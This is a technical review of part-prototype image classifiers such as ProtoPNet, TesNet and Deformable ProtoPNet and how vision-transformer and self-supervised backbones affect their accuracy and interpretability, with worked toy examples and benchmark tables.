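# Part-prototype networks on vision transformers and self-supervised backbones

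## How a part-prototype network works and what a transformer backbone changes

A part-prototype network is an image classifier that compares regions of a picture with learned examples of object parts, such as the head of one bird species or the headlamp of one car model. It adds up the similarity scores for each class and predicts the class with the highest total. These comparisons also serve as the explanation, because a user can see which region matched which example. Post-hoc methods, by contrast, fit a separate explanation to a model after it has been trained.

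*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the part-prototype network under the name ProtoPNet. The network consists of a pretrained backbone, which turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, and a prototype head, which is everything after the backbone. ProtoPNet used convolutional backbones. Later work has put prototype heads on vision transformers and on backbones trained on images without labels, and has also changed the prototypes. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on part-prototype models and concluded that the main open problem is still the number and quality of the prototypes. A higher score on a bird benchmark is weak evidence of progress on that problem because of how the network computes its answer.

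### From a photograph to class scores

Suppose the input is a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow, scaled to 224 by 224 pixels. The backbone consists of the convolutional layers of a standard network (VGG, ResNet or DenseNet), pretrained on a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet, plus two small extra layers. It outputs a 7 by 7 grid. Each position in the grid holds a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers and corresponds by location to a square of 32 by 32 pixels in the photograph.

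The head stores ten prototypes per class. A prototype is a vector of the same length as the feature vectors, meant to stand for one object part. For a prototype $p$ and the feature vector $z$ at some position, the head computes a similarity from their squared distance:

$$s(z,p)=\log\frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

A short distance gives a large similarity, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the similarity finite when the distance is zero. The 49 similarities of one prototype form its similarity map. Enlarging this map to the size of the photograph gives a heat map that shows where the prototype matches.

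The head then keeps only the highest of the 49 values in each map. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype for that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Because the head uses only the maximum, the score does not depend on whether the best match is on the bird or in the background.

A final linear layer turns these scores into class scores. The score of class $k$ is $\sum_j w_{kj}\,g_j$, where $g_j$ is the maximum for prototype $j$. The weight $w_{kj}$ starts at 1 if the prototype belongs to class $k$ and at −0.5 if it belongs to another class. A softmax converts the class scores into probabilities.

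To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose the grid has four positions with two numbers each. The bird's head is at top left (0.9, 0.1), sky at top right (0.2, 0.2), the wing at bottom left (0.1, 0.8) and a branch at bottom right (0.3, 0.2). The two classes, sparrow and woodpecker, have two prototypes each, and $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

| Prototype | Vector | Best position | Squared distance | Similarity |
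|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow head | (0.9, 0.2) | top left (head) | 0.01 | 3.92 |
| Sparrow wing | (0.1, 1.0) | bottom left (wing) | 0.04 | 3.03 |
| Woodpecker head | (0.6, 0.1) | top left (head) | 0.09 | 2.39 |
| Woodpecker wing | (0.5, 0.8) | bottom left (wing) | 0.16 | 1.92 |

The similarity map of the sparrow-head prototype has four values: 3.92 on the head, 1.09 on the sky, 0.68 on the wing and 1.30 on the branch. The sparrow class scores 3.92 + 3.03 − 0.5 × (2.39 + 1.92) = 4.80, and the woodpecker class scores 2.39 + 1.92 − 0.5 × (3.92 + 3.03) = 0.83. Both scores are calculated from the unrounded similarities. The softmax gives the sparrow class a probability of about 98%.

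### The two losses, and projection

Chen and colleagues train the network with species labels only; no one marks heads or wings. In the first stage of training they hold the class weights fixed and adjust the backbone and the prototypes together. The quantity to minimise is the usual cross-entropy, which penalises wrong predictions, plus $\lambda_1\,\mathrm{Clst}+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{Sep}$, where

$$\mathrm{Clst}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p\in P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z\in f(x_i)}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

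$$\mathrm{Sep}=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{p\notin P_{y_i}}\;\min_{z\in f(x_i)}\lVert z-p\rVert^2$$

$f(x_i)$ is the feature grid of training image $x_i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes of its class. The cluster loss pulls at least one feature vector of every image towards at least one prototype of the right class. The separation loss pushes all the image's feature vectors away from the prototypes of other classes. The toy photograph adds 0.01 to the average in the cluster loss and −0.09 to the average in the separation loss.

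Neither loss constrains where in the image the nearest vector lies, or requires it to lie on the same body part in the next image. A patch of reeds that appears behind only one species would satisfy both losses. Chen and colleagues found that prototypes whose nearest training patches came from a mixture of classes were usually background, and they could prune these automatically. But this pruning would not remove background that appears with only one species.

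The second stage is projection. After the first stage a prototype is a free vector that no image need ever produce, so there is nothing to show a user. Projection replaces it with the nearest feature vector from a real training image of the same class:

$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\lVert z-p_j\rVert$$

where $Z_j$ collects the feature vectors of all training images of that class. Each prototype now has a picture. Chen and colleagues stretch its similarity map over the source image, keep the pixels at or above the 95th percentile, and draw the smallest rectangle around them.

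Moving the prototypes could damage the classifier, so Chen and colleagues prove a bound on the change in class scores. If the prototypes move little, the correct class's score falls by at most $\Delta=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$ and no other class's score rises by more than $\Delta$. Here $m'$ is the number of prototypes per class, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, grows with the movement allowed. A correct prediction does not change if the top two classes' scores are at least $2\Delta$ apart. The guarantee is weak in practice because the product inside the logarithm always exceeds 2, so with ten prototypes per class the required gap is at least 20 log 2, or about 13.9. In the toy case, if the nearest real sparrow feature to the head prototype is (0.8, 0.2), the sparrow's score falls only from 4.80 to 4.41 and the woodpecker's rises from 0.83 to 1.03, so the prediction is still sparrow.

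The third stage retrains only the class weights and pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network relies less on reasoning like "this is a sparrow because it lacks a woodpecker's head".

The claim that the model is interpretable depends largely on projection. Elhadri and colleagues give three grounds for that claim: the decision layer is a simple linear sum, the decision rests on the prototypes alone, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees the first two. Projection helps with the third, because the vector in the comparison comes from a training image, but it does not show what the vector encodes. A user who sees a crop of a blue wing cannot tell whether the match depends on the blue, the shape or the texture. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *This Looks Like Those*, address this by showing several training patches for one prototype,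 so that the user can see a common property such as a shade of blue. Elhadri and colleagues point out that the user still has to guess what the common property is.

On bird images cropped to the bird, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes (78.0% against 81.5% with ResNet-152), and it was more accurate with both VGG networks. Chen and colleagues did not measure prototype quality. They showed examples in which the patches nearest to a prototype were all albatross heads or all yellow wing stripes, and said that a prototype's nearest patches generally show the same feature.

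### What a vision transformer does differently

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, applied the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as they could. The vision transformer cuts a 224 by 224 image into 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, maps each square linearly to a vector, and adds a learned code for the square's position in the image. The resulting vectors are called patch tokens. The sequence also includes a class token, a vector that doesn't correspond to any square. It collects information from the whole image, and the classifier uses its final value.

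The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, twelve in the smaller models. Each layer contains self-attention, which computes three vectors from every token $i$: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The token then receives a weighted average of all the values:

$$a_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right),\qquad \text{update}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

with $D_h$ the length of the query and key vectors. The weights depend on content, and distance in the image sets no limit. If the token over the branch puts a weight of 0.6 on the token over the head, most of its update comes from the head. After several layers the vector at the branch's position may describe the head better than it describes the branch.

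This matters because of how people attach a prototype head to a transformer. *ProtoPFormer* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the direct method, which removes the class token and passes the remaining tokens to the prototype layer as if they were a convolutional grid. The remaining steps, including the heat map, are the same as in a convolutional network. But the heat map marks a token's position, and the token's content may have come from elsewhere in the image.

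A token retains information about its original patch, partly because each layer adds its update to the old vector instead of replacing it. Xue and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which patch tokens remained strongly similar to their own image locations. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image attention reaches. In the lowest layers, some attention heads (the parallel copies of self-attention within a layer) already covered most of the image, while others attended to nearby patches. The average attention distance grew with depth.

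Convolutional features are also less local than the 7 by 7 grid suggests. A convolution mixes each position with its immediate neighbours, but the mixing compounds from layer to layer. After the thirteen 3 by 3 convolutions and five pooling steps of VGG-16, one position of the final grid depends on a window 212 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. ProtoPNet's heat map assigns that position to a square 32 pixels wide. The two kinds of backbone therefore differ in degree. In a convolutional network, information spreads step by step, and pixels near the centre of the window usually count for most. In a transformer, information can cross the whole image in a single layer, and it flows between positions according to their similarity instead of their distance. Elhadri and colleagues list spatial misalignment, where the explanation highlights one region while the score depends on another, among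 the standing problems of part-prototype models in general.

### Pretraining with labels and without

Xue and colleagues use two families of vision transformer as backbones, DeiT and CaiT, both pretrained with supervision on ImageNet-1k, which has 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. This training uses one label per image. The objective requires only that the final class vector be right, so a patch token doesn't have to describe its patch.

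In *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) suspected that supervised training was limiting transformers by reducing a rich image to a single category. Their alternative, DINO, trains two networks of the same architecture, a student and a teacher, without labels.

1. From one image, DINO makes a set $V$ of crops: two large ones, which typically cover more than half the image, and several small ones.
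2. The teacher processes only the large crops, and the student processes all of them. Each network turns its class token into a probability distribution over a fixed number of outputs that have no assigned meaning.
3. The student's weights change so that its distribution $P_s$ for one crop matches the teacher's distribution $P_t$ for a different crop of the same image. The loss is the sum of $-P_t(x)\log P_s(x')$ over each large crop $x$ and every other crop $x'$ in $V$.
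4. The teacher's weights follow the student's as a slow moving average.

Without a safeguard, the two networks could agree by giving the same output for every image. DINO prevents this by subtracting a running mean from the teacher's outputs and sharpening their distribution. The slow average also matters. When Caron and colleagues used a plain copy of the student as the teacher, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.1%.

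Matching small crops to large ones rewards features that identify an object from a fragment, which is one reason to expect those features to carry useful information about parts. The best-known evidence comes from attention maps. Caron and colleagues took the final layer's attention from the class token, kept the patches that held 60% of its weight, and measured their overlap with hand-drawn object outlines. For a small transformer with 16-pixel patches, the Jaccard similarity was 45.9 with DINO, 27.3 with supervised pretraining and 22.0 with random weights.

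That number concerns whole objects and the class token, but a prototype head needs parts and patch tokens. Caron and colleagues also tested the patch tokens by using nearest neighbours to track objects from one video frame to the next. The gap there was much smaller. With 8-pixel patches, DINO scored 69.9 and the supervised transformer 66.0. The property is not unique to transformers. Caron and colleagues say that self-supervised convolutional networks also contain segmentation information, though extracting it takes dedicated methods. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025), a review, nevertheless describes the property as missing from convolutional architectures.

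DINO's loss acts only on the class token, so whatever its patch tokens encode is a by-product. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) adds a loss for the patch tokens, taken from the earlier method iBOT. Some patches are hidden from the student but not from the teacher, and the student must reproduce the teacher's output at each hidden position. This ties each token to the content of its own patch, which should help a prototype find the same part again. It also trains the network to infer that content from the surroundings, which is less clearly useful if the score should depend only on the marked region.

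The strongest reason to expect part-like features from DINOv2 is a figure by Oquab and colleagues. They reduced the patch tokens of related images to their three main directions of variation and displayed these as colours. The same parts took the same colours despite changes in pose, style and even the kind of object. The figure is striking, but it shows only selected images and includes no measurement.

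DINOv2 also changed the training data. Oquab and colleagues assembled 142 million images by searching a pool of 1.2 billion for images similar to those in existing curated datasets, including several fine-grained ones. They removed near-duplicates of benchmark test images, but a good result on fine-grained classes with this backbone may still reflect the choice of data as well as the training method.

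Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) report in *DINOv3* that, in models above about 300 million parameters, patch features deteriorate during long pretraining even as the model keeps getting better at recognising images. The damage is visible in maps of the similarity between one patch and all others, which are close to what a prototype head computes. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, keeps the pairwise similarities among an image's patch tokens close to those of an earlier state of the network. They used it to train a model of 7 billion parameters, which they then distilled into smaller ones.

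### The benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from three datasets whose classes differ only in detail. CUB-200-2011 (CUB) has 5,994 training and 5,794 test photographs of 200 bird species, with a bounding box for each bird and the positions of 15 keypoints such as the beak, crown and tail. Stanford Cars has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and Stanford Dogs covers 120 breeds. Only CUB has part keypoints, so most measurements of whether a prototype stays on one part use birds. Elhadri and colleagues cite the shortage of datasets with part annotations as an obstacle to evaluation.

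Accuracy figures can be hard to compare even within one dataset. Chen and colleagues' networks scored four to six percentage points lower on full CUB photographs than on photographs cropped to the bird (72.7% against 78.0% with VGG-19), while Xue and colleagues use full images throughout. Stanford Dogs takes its photographs from ImageNet, so a backbone pretrained on ImageNet has an advantage there that is unrelated to the prototype head.

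### How accuracy can rise by itself

A new backbone could improve accuracy, locality and semantic coherence. Accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly. Locality is how much a prototype's score depends on the small region shown as its explanation. Semantic coherence is how consistently one prototype responds to the same object part in different images.

If the backbone in the toy example used self-attention, it might copy the content of the bird's head to the token over the branch, which becomes (0.9, 0.2), while the token over the head drifts to (0.9, 0.5). The sparrow-head prototype would then match the branch token, at bottom right, perfectly, with a similarity of 4.61. The sparrow's class score would rise from 4.80 to 5.53 and the woodpecker's would fall from 0.83 to 0.40, which widens the margin. Over a whole test set, wider margins would turn some errors into correct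 answers. But the heat map would mark the branch, even though the score depends on pixels at the other end of the picture. In the next photograph, the head's content may land on the sky or the tail, and the class score would be no worse, because the network takes the maximum similarity over all positions.

A prototype can also have either locality or coherence without the other. One that responds to any patch of streaky brown plumage may be local, depending only on the marked region, but incoherent, because it marks the crown in one photograph and the back in another. Another prototype may be coherent, with a map that peaks on the head in every photograph, but not local, because the token there also encodes the colour of the wing and painting over the wing changes the score. The second case is more deceptive because the marked regions look right.

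The published results are consistent with all of this. When Caron and colleagues fine-tuned whole networks on Stanford Cars, DINO pretraining beat supervised pretraining by only 0.9 points. Its advantage in how well attention overlapped with object outlines was much larger, at 18.6 points. Xue and colleagues found that adding ProtoPNet's head to DeiT-Ti, a small transformer, raised accuracy on CUB from 80.57% to 81.36%, even though the prototypes drifted towards the background.

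Locality can be tested by altering the image outside the marked region and checking whether the prototype's score changes. Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark for spatial misalignment that does this by perturbing the background. Testing coherence requires part annotations. Later comparisons report consistency, stability and distinctiveness scores, which use CUB's keypoints or the marked regions themselves. Similarity scores also may not match human judgement. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce a case from ProtoTree, a related model that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, in which pairs of patches that a person might not call alike have similarity scores from 0.960 to 0.993.

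## TesNet: prototypes kept at right angles to one another

ProtoPNet gives each class ten prototypes, but nothing in its training makes them differ. One close match between a prototype and a patch satisfies the cluster loss for an image, and the other nine prototypes can learn the same feature. *Interpretable Image Recognition by Constructing Transparent Embedding Space* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) shows a photograph of a European goldfinch on which the three prototypes that contributed most to ProtoPNet's class score all marked the wing. These matches look like three separate reasons for the prediction, but they may all be the same reason.

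Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, argue that classification training itself causes this. Late in training, cross-entropy tends to pull a class's features towards their mean, an effect known as neural collapse, and the prototypes move with the features.

TesNet, by Wang and colleagues, adds two losses to counter the problem. One keeps the prototypes of each class at right angles to each other, and the other moves the prototypes of different classes apart. The backbone is still convolutional, and training still needs only class labels.

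### From distance to direction

ProtoPNet compares a patch with a prototype by distance. TesNet uses a dot product:

$$g_j=\max_{z\in f(x)} z\cdot b_j,\qquad \lVert b_j\rVert=1$$

Here $b_j$ is a prototype of length 1 and $z$ is the feature vector at some position, so their dot product is the length of $z$ times the cosine of the angle between them. *Interpretable Image Classification with Adaptive Prototype-based Vision Transformers* (Ma, Donnelly and colleagues, 2024) describes TesNet's measure as cosine similarity, but this is exact only for the training losses, which divide by the length of $z$. The class scores don't divide by it, which is why the goldfinch's wing could score 5.792 even though a cosine can't exceed 1. A long feature vector can therefore score highly against a prototype that points in a rather different direction.

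Wang and colleagues object to comparing features with prototypes by distance because this implicitly assumes that features form a Gaussian cloud around each prototype, which they consider too simple for image features. Using directions also gives "different" a definite meaning, since two vectors at right angles have no component in common. TesNet keeps ProtoPNet's cluster and separation losses but computes them with cosines.

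### The orthonormality loss

Stack the $M$ prototypes of class $c$ as the rows of a matrix $B^{(c)}$. Each entry of $B^{(c)}B^{(c)\top}$ is the dot product of two prototypes. If all of them have length 1 and stand at right angles, this product is the identity matrix $I_M$, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The orthonormality loss measures how far each class is from that state:

$$L_{\mathrm{orth}}=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\big\lVert B^{(c)}B^{(c)\top}-I_M\big\rVert_F^2$$

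The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared entries. TesNet rescales every prototype to length 1 after each update, so only the off-diagonal entries contribute to the loss. The loss for a class is therefore twice the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of its prototypes.

Suppose each feature has two numbers, the first for yellow and the second for black, and a species has a yellow wing and a black cap. Its first prototype is (1, 0), and its second is a near-duplicate, (0.96, 0.28), about 16 degrees away. Their dot product is 0.96, so the loss is 2 × 0.96² = 1.84. Turning the second prototype to (0, 1) brings the loss to zero.

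| Patch | Feature vector | First prototype | Second, before | Second, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | (5, 1) | 5.00 | 5.08 | 1.00 |
| Cap | (1, 4) | 1.00 | 2.08 | 4.00 |
| Branch | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

Both prototypes peak on the wing before the change, but the second peaks on the cap afterwards, which is what Wang and colleagues want.

The loss only weakly encourages orthogonality, however. Wang and colleagues multiply it by 0.0001, so the near-duplicate pair adds less than 0.0002 to the total. Its gradient with respect to the angle is also proportional to $\sin 2\theta$, so it nearly vanishes when two prototypes almost coincide. Jia and colleagues note more generally that a soft penalty like this can't guarantee orthogonality when it conflicts with cross-entropy.

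### Keeping the classes apart

The second loss works on whole classes. All the weighted sums of a class's ten prototypes form a ten-dimensional subspace, just as two arrows on a floor define the plane of the floor. *Grassmannian Learning* (2018) describes a Grassmann manifold as a space of subspaces, where each point is an entire subspace. For example, all the planes through the origin in three dimensions form one such manifold. Tilting a plane moves it to another point on the manifold, but drawing different axes on the same plane leaves it at the same point.

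To measure the distance between two classes, Wang and colleagues use the matrix $B^\top B$, which projects any vector onto the class's subspace and is the same whichever perpendicular axes describe it:

$$d(c_1,c_2)=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big\lVert B^{(c_1)\top}B^{(c_1)}-B^{(c_2)\top}B^{(c_2)}\big\rVert_F$$

The loss is minus the sum of these distances over all pairs of classes. For example, if one class has prototypes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), its projection matrix has diagonal (1, 1, 0). If a second class has prototypes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), its matrix has diagonal (1, 0, 1), and the distance between the two classes is 1. If the second class instead has (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6, 0), the distance is 0, because both pairs of prototypes span the same plane.

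The class subspaces can't all be perpendicular to one another, so the loss can only spread them out. With ResNet and DenseNet backbones, the vectors have 64 dimensions, enough for only six perpendicular ten-dimensional subspaces, but CUB has 200 species.

Projection then replaces each prototype with the patch from its class that has the largest dot product with it. After this step, the prototypes may no longer be at right angles. Two perpendicular prototypes can even receive the same patch if one long feature vector is the best match for both.

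### Accuracy, and where the gain came from

Wang and colleagues compared TesNet with ProtoPNet and plain networks on CUB, training all three on the same augmented photographs, cropped to the bird. Their ablation adds the two losses one at a time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Backbone | No prototypes | ProtoPNet | TesNet without either loss | With orthonormality | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
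| VGG-16 | 73.3 | 77.2 | 79.2 | 79.4 | 81.3 |
| VGG-19 | 74.7 | 77.6 | 79.8 | 80.3 | 81.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.2 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.7 |
| DenseNet-121 | 81.8 | 79.0 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 84.8 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.1 | 80.8 | 82.6 | 83.0 | 84.6 |

The full TesNet beats ProtoPNet by 4.2 percentage points on average. It gains about 2.5 of those points without either loss, so they come from the new similarity measure and the other changes to the head. Class separation adds about 1.6 points. The orthonormality loss adds 0.15, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. Wang and colleagues say this loss improves accuracy by up to 0.7 points, but don't mention that accuracy with ResNet-152 fell by 1.3.

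On Stanford Cars, the orthonormality loss lowered accuracy on three of the six backbones, by up to one percentage point, and class separation raised it on all six. The full TesNet reached 92.6% with DenseNet-161, compared with 89.5% for ProtoPNet and 92.5% for the plain network.

The benefit of the class-separation loss is surprisingly large, given that it can change the total loss by at most about 0.006 at the published weight of 0.0000001 and with perpendicular prototypes. Wang and colleagues never ran it without the orthonormality loss, so its effect on its own is unknown.

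Later papers report different accuracies for TesNet on CUB. Ma, Donnelly and colleagues quote 81.5% with DenseNet-161 and attribute it to the TesNet paper, which reports 84.6%. Their figure for Cars, 92.6%, matches the TesNet paper. The lower CUB figure adds about three points to the apparent lead of their own transformer-based network over TesNet.

### What right angles do and do not guarantee

The accuracy results provide little evidence about whether TesNet solved the problem of duplicate prototypes. Its solution assumes that perpendicular prototypes will represent different body parts. This is somewhat plausible, since a backbone often gives a head and a wing quite different features, and a prototype pushed away from one may well match the other. But a direction in feature space describes what a patch looks like, and one patch can have several properties at once, so two perpendicular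 prototypes could still match the same body part.

In the toy example, suppose the wing is barred with black as well as yellow, so that its vector is (5, 4.5) instead of (5, 1). The prototypes (1, 0) and (0, 1) now score 5 and 4.5 on the wing, and the second scores only 4 on the cap. Both prototypes therefore score highest on the wing, even though the orthonormality loss is still zero. If this wing patch is also the best match for both prototypes across the training images, projection replaces both with the same vector.

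The loss also does not determine which perpendicular axes the prototypes take. In the earlier example of the plain yellow wing, rotating the perpendicular pair to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) changes neither of TesNet's geometric losses. But the first prototype now scores exactly 3.8 on both the wing and the cap, so a slight difference in lighting would decide which part it marks. Jia and colleagues raise this ambiguity about their own network, in which the prototypes of a class are exactly perpendicular. They add one loss that concentrates each similarity map and another that penalises overlap between maps. In TesNet, any preference for axes that correspond to parts has to come from the remaining losses, whose only supervision is the species label.

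The penalty also doesn't depend on whether a prototype lies on the bird. If the branch is dark, with the vector (1, 5), the prototype (0, 1) scores 5 on the branch and only 4 on the cap. A prototype on the branch adds nothing to the penalty as long as it is perpendicular to the others. *Diverse by Design* (2026) uses a separate loss to discourage activation on the background.

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct test. Its prototypes are fixed coordinate axes, so they are exactly perpendicular from the start. The network also makes the prototypes compete at every image position, so a high score for one lowers the others' scores. Removing this competition made the prototypes more redundant, although they were still exactly perpendicular. Accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0% on CUB but rose slightly on Stanford Dogs, from 86.9% to 87.2%.

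Orthogonality can still help. When Jia and colleagues removed the exact orthogonality constraint from their network, its consistency score on CUB fell from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing either of the spatial losses lowered the score by less than four points. However, the consistency score measures only whether each prototype matches the same part across images, so ten prototypes that all matched the beak would get a perfect score.

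Overlap between prototypes isn't always a fault, either. *Diverse by Design* points out that of two prototypes on a wing, one may pick out the tip and the other the bar, and it counts them as redundant only to the extent that they cover the same pixels.

### What has been measured

Wang and colleagues measured accuracy, but their evidence about the prototypes themselves consists of pictures. In the goldfinch example, TesNet's three strongest prototypes marked the wing, the head and the brown plumage, while ProtoPNet's all marked the wing. A second figure shows the correlations between prototypes as coloured grids, without a summary number. ProtoPNet's prototypes are visibly correlated, while TesNet's are nearly uncorrelated even without the orthonormality loss, and adding the loss makes little further difference. Wang and colleagues don't say whether the grids show the prototypes before or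 after projection.

Other researchers have since scored TesNet's prototypes. *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced the consistency and stability scores and found consistency as low as 15.1 for ProtoPNet on CUB. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) lists consistency scores between 46.8 and 63.1 for TesNet on five convolutional backbones. Jia and colleagues found a much smaller gap in consistency, with 56.0 for ProtoPNet and 61.5 for TesNet, and almost no difference in stability (42.0 and 41.8). TesNet's prototypes are probably more coherent than ProtoPNet's, but the size of the improvement depends heavily on the set-up.

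Ma, Donnelly and colleagues report locality results from the test in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (2023), which alters an image and records how the prototypes respond. With a ResNet-34 backbone, the marked location changed by 16.0% for TesNet and 24.0% for ProtoPNet, and the similarity score changed by 3.4% and 23.7%, respectively. Part of the gap in similarity scores may come from the formulas, because ProtoPNet's logarithm is very steep near a perfect match and TesNet's dot product isn't.

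People also seem to find TesNet's prototypes easier to understand. In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023), annotators shown prototypes from two methods chose TesNet's as the more interpretable 73% of the time. They judged each prototype on its own, so the result doesn't show whether the ten prototypes of a class differ from one another.

All these comparisons, and the later tests on transformers, are between complete networks, so none of them isolates the effect of the orthonormality loss. Xue and colleagues reran TesNet on DeiT and CaiT, and Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025) reran it on DINO and DINOv2 in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*. Zhu, Fan and colleagues suggest that orthogonality may explain why TesNet's prototypes overlap less than ProtoPNet's, but warn that prototypes scattered over the background can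 also score highly on distinctiveness.

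## Deformable ProtoPNet: prototypes whose pieces can move

A prototype in ProtoPNet or TesNet is normally a single vector that matches one position of the feature grid. It can also be a block of vectors, such as 2 by 2 or 3 by 3, which covers a larger region and records that region's layout, but the layout is rigid. For example, a block might come from a photograph of a bird facing right, with the crown at top left and the beak at top right. If the bird in the next photograph tips its head down, the block's top-right vector is compared with sky, and the similarity falls even though the crown and beak are both visible.

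*Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2021) lets each piece (a vector in the block) shift to a position that the network predicts from the image. The idea comes from deformable convolutions, which shift the inputs of a convolutional filter in the same way.

### How the pieces move

The convolutional backbone outputs a 14 by 14 grid, where each position corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels. The pieces of a 2 by 2 prototype start at the corners of a 3 by 3 area, so the prototype initially spans the same width as a 3 by 3 one. The head computes the similarity in five steps.

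1. It rescales every feature vector and every piece to the length $r=1/\sqrt{\rho}$, where $\rho$ is the number of pieces. For a 2 by 2 prototype, $r$ is 0.5.
2. Two small convolutional layers take the feature grid as input. At every position they output a vertical and a horizontal offset for each piece, which makes 8 numbers for a 2 by 2 prototype and 18 for a 3 by 3 one.
3. The offsets are usually fractions, so the head interpolates a feature vector between the four nearest grid positions.
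4. It adds up the dot products of the pieces with the features at their new positions:

$$g_{a,b}=\sum_{m,n} p_{m,n}\cdot z_{a+m+\Delta_1,\;b+n+\Delta_2}$$

5. It repeats this for every centre $(a,b)$ and keeps the highest value.

Because of the rescaling, this sum is the cosine between the whole prototype and the matched features, and each piece of a 2 by 2 prototype contributes a quarter of its own cosine. Ordinary interpolation would break this property, because the weighted average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. Donnelly and colleagues therefore average the squares and take the square root, number by number:

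$$z=\sqrt{(1-\alpha)(1-\beta)z_1^2+(1-\alpha)\beta z_2^2+\alpha(1-\beta)z_3^2+\alpha\beta z_4^2}$$

Here $z_1$ to $z_4$ are the four neighbouring vectors, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the fractional parts of the position. The squared length of the result is a weighted average of the neighbours' squared lengths, which all equal $r^2$, so the length is always $r$.

### One displaced piece

Suppose the lower two pieces of the prototype with the crown and the beak show the nape and the throat. The prototype is centred at row 6, column 8 of the grid, so the beak piece starts at row 5, column 9, where the new photograph shows sky. The predicted offset moves this piece down 1.5 rows to row 6.5, halfway between two grid positions. The other three offsets are zero.

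Suppose each feature has length 1 and consists of two numbers, one for beak and one for sky. The beak piece is (1, 0), and the features at rows 6 and 7 are (0.8, 0.6) and (1, 0). Their ordinary average is (0.9, 0.3), which has length 0.95. The formula above gives (0.906, 0.424), which has length 1 and a cosine of 0.906 with the beak piece.

| Piece | Cosine if rigid | Cosine if movable |
|---|---|---|
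| Crown | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Beak | 0.200 | 0.906 |
| Nape | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Throat | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Whole prototype (average) | 0.725 | 0.901 |

The offsets depend on the image and the position but not on the prototype. The same shift of 1.5 rows moves the top-right piece of every prototype centred at row 6, column 8, whether that piece represents a beak or a wing bar. With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, all 2,000 prototypes share one set of offsets at each centre. Donnelly and colleagues list this sharing as a limitation. Their loss also doesn't penalize long offsets, so nothing directly keeps the pieces of a prototype close together.

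### The margin and the orthogonality between pieces

Training follows ProtoPNet's three stages, with cluster and separation losses based on cosines. Donnelly and colleagues also make classification harder during the first stage. They subtract 0.1 radians from the angle $\theta$ between the features and each prototype of a wrong class, with a minimum of zero. If the prototype in the example belonged to the wrong species, its similarity would rise from 0.90 to 0.94. To reduce the loss, training must then push the features further away from prototypes of other classes.

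A second addition extends TesNet's orthonormality loss from whole prototypes to their pieces. Donnelly and colleagues observed that movable pieces often became duplicates, so they applied the loss to all pieces of a class together, or 40 vectors for ten 2 by 2 prototypes. The loss has a weight of 0.1, compared with 0.0001 in TesNet. After allowing for the shorter vectors, the penalty on each pair is about 60 times as strong as in TesNet.

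Projection moves all pieces of a prototype to features from the same training image, which Donnelly and colleagues say promotes cohesion among the pieces. The positions may again be fractional, so a projected piece can blend up to four real feature vectors. The explanation shows each piece as a 16-by-16-pixel box around its position.

### Accuracy with and without movement

Donnelly and colleagues trained rigid and movable versions on full CUB photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

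| Backbone | No prototypes | ProtoPNet | 3×3 rigid | 3×3 movable | 2×2 rigid | 2×2 movable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 67.9 | 73.8 | 76.0 | 75.7 |
| VGG-19 | 71.3 | 72.6 | 71.1 | 75.4 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.0 | 72.4 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 85.9 | 86.1 | 86.4 | 86.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.2 | 74.3 | 78.2 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 79.6 |
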